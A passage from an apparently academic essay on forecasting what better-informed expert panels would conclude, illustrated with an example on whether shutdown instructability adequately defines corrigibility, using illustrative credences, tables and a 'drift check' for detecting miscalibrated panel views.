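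Such disagreements don't always matter. Carlsmith points out that two people with slightly different concepts of honesty can both behave honestly in the cases that matter. If both groups would accept a stricter definition that forbids all manipulation, a developer can use it without deciding which group's way of reflecting is right. This may give up some benefits that the second group cares about.

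### The limit of a perfect panel

Making the panel better informed also makes the surrogate query more like the direct query that it was supposed to replace. Let r be the chance that the panel approves an adequate definition, w the chance that it approves an inadequate one, and d the Predictor's direct answer. The surrogate answer is then

w + (r − w) × d.

With the earlier approval rates of 90% and 30%, a direct answer of 0.30 gives a surrogate answer of 0.48. If better information changes the rates to 95% and 10%, the surrogate answer falls to about 0.36. For a panel that never makes a mistake (r = 1 and w = 0), the surrogate answer equals the direct answer of 0.30, so the user gains nothing by mentioning experts.

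The same thing happens if adequacy is partly a matter of standards. "Adequate" may then mean "what sufficiently well-informed people would accept", which would make the two queries the same question. Spelling out that definition could help people who had been using the word loosely. But the ideal panel will never meet, so nobody can count its votes, and the surrogate query loses its one practical advantage.

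Human experts would probably keep some blind spots however much they knew, so the surrogate answer would always differ somewhat from the direct one. This doesn't help defend the surrogate, because the only difference would be that its answer included mistakes nobody could detect.

It is also unclear where the idealisation should stop. Any panel could have another year, another critic, or another group to check its reasoning. The stopping point doesn't matter much if these additions stop changing the forecast, but if they keep changing it, the answer depends on where the user chooses to stop.

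### Panels that organisers can partly check

The best case for idealised panels is that they don't have to be perfect to be useful. A panel with forty hours is better informed than one with four, and organisers can still convene it occasionally. The table compares three panels, using made-up accuracies for yes-or-no questions and assuming that the forecaster's mistakes are unrelated to the panel's.

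| Time per researcher | Panel is right | Forecast matches the panel | Surrogate answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 70% | 90% | 66% |
| 40 hours | 80% | 85% | 71% |
| 1,000 hours | 90% | 65% | 62% |

Forecasting the middle panel's verdicts gives the best answers here. The panel that studies longest reaches the best verdicts, but the forecaster has too little experience with such verdicts to predict them well. With a better forecaster, the best panel to forecast would be further down the table.

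Audits can measure only the column for how often the forecast matches the panel, and how often the panel is right remains unknown. A good record at forty hours of study is weaker evidence about accuracy at 1,000 hours than at slightly more than forty, because a much longer study may turn up new arguments, while a little extra time mostly helps people understand the arguments they already have.

Organisers can also check whether the Predictor correctly forecasts the effect of more information. They could randomly assign some researchers to spend four hours on a question and others to spend forty, then compare the difference between the two groups' judgments with the difference the Predictor forecast. A Predictor that only repeats current opinion would do badly whenever the extra hours changed people's minds. This test doesn't require anyone to know the right answer.

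So the reply works for panels that researchers could actually convene in an experiment, but it helps little with a panel given ten years to reflect, because there are no comparable cases.

### The drift check

A forecast of a better-informed panel can also reveal a mistake in the panel's present view. If a group of researchers is rational, it can't expect further evidence to move its credence in a particular direction. Any movement that it could foresee, it should already have made. In symbols,

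C_now = E(C_later | the evidence available now),

where C is the panel's credence that the definition is adequate and E is the expected value.

The example from Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh follows this rule. After the first piece of evidence, the probability is 0.4. The remaining evidence will raise it to 0.5 with probability 2/3 or lower it to 0.2 with probability 1/3. The weighted average of these outcomes is still 0.4, so the expected change is zero for someone who knows only the first piece.

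Suppose the twelve researchers put their credence at 0.70, and the Predictor forecasts that further study would lower it to 0.55 on average. If the Predictor has the same evidence as the researchers, its forecast is right, and the researchers would respond sensibly to what they learned, then 0.70 is already too high, and they can correct it without spending the extra hours.

Each of those conditions can fail. The Predictor might already have the counterexample that the researchers would find. It could then predict the drift when they couldn't, just as a seller who knew both pieces of evidence could foresee the fall from 0.4 to 0.2. The researchers' credence would still need correcting, but they wouldn't have reasoned badly. The later panel might instead be mistaken, for example because its members gradually gave in to a persuasive colleague. Or the forecast might be wrong. A user can tell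 these cases apart only by asking for the reasons behind the predicted change and showing them to the researchers.

The check works for credences but can fail when applied to votes. Suppose each of twelve researchers has a credence of 0.6 and approves anything above 0.5, so all twelve approve. After more study, each is equally likely to end up at 0.9 or 0.3. The average credence is still expected to be 0.6, but only about six will still approve, so the predicted loss of six votes isn't evidence of an error.

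Credences also normally spread out as people learn more, which isn't a mistake in itself. But on the political statements in Evans's pilot, accuracy didn't improve enough to justify the extra confidence. The drift check wouldn't catch this if the errors in the two directions cancelled out, so organisers need calibration tests as well. An absence of drift also doesn't show that a panel is right, since people who never learn anything don't drift either.

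### Shutdown instructability before four panels

Suppose a user asks the Predictor for each of four panels' average credence that shutdown instructability is an acceptable definition of corrigibility. Each query intervenes on the same twelve researchers, so differences between the panels' averages don't come from who chose to study the definition. All the probabilities are illustrative.

| Panel | Forecast credence | Can organisers check it? |
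|---|---|---|
| Four hours with the 2015 and 2023 papers | 0.70 | Yes, on many definitions |
| Forty hours, with the best known objections and replies | 0.55 | Yes, on a few |
| 400 hours, with mathematicians to help | 0.45 | Perhaps once |
| Ten years, every relevant argument and no career worries | 0.35 | No |

The Predictor's direct answer is 0.30. The steady fall from 0.70 in the first row suggests that the definition's appeal depends on people not having studied it for long, so the user should give the 0.70 little weight as evidence that the definition is sound. The user also shouldn't count the 0.35 and the 0.30 as two separate warnings, because both come from the same Predictor and may rest on the same argument.

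The fall from 0.70 to 0.55 is the most useful part of the pattern, because organisers can test it for about $109,000. Before they do, the user should ask the Predictor for the argument behind the fall, as with a gap between the direct and surrogate answers. If the Predictor can't produce one, it may have learned that researchers usually become more critical of any definition over time. The user can check this by running the same four queries on other definitions. A similar fall for all of them would still be a reason to discount first impressions, but not to prefer a rival definition.

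If the forecasts instead fell from 0.70 to 0.40 and then rose to 0.65, they would probably reflect a prediction that researchers would find a serious objection and later answer it. The conclusion of a real panel that stopped after forty hours would then be misleading, and the user should look for the answer to the objection before abandoning the definition.

If all four forecasts were 0.70, the definition might be robust, or the Predictor might be unable to predict what further study would reveal. The spread of outcomes it predicts for the 400-hour panel can distinguish these cases. If it predicts that the panel will end up between 0.65 and 0.75, there is little point in paying for the study. If it assigns a probability of about 71% to 0.95 and about 29% to 0.10, the average is still about 0.70, but the study could be well worth its cost of about $1.1 million, at least for a company about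 to build its shutdown system around the definition.

The average could also stay steady while a split grows, like the one between the two views of manipulation. More hours probably wouldn't resolve that split, so the user should ask a separate question about each side's standard.
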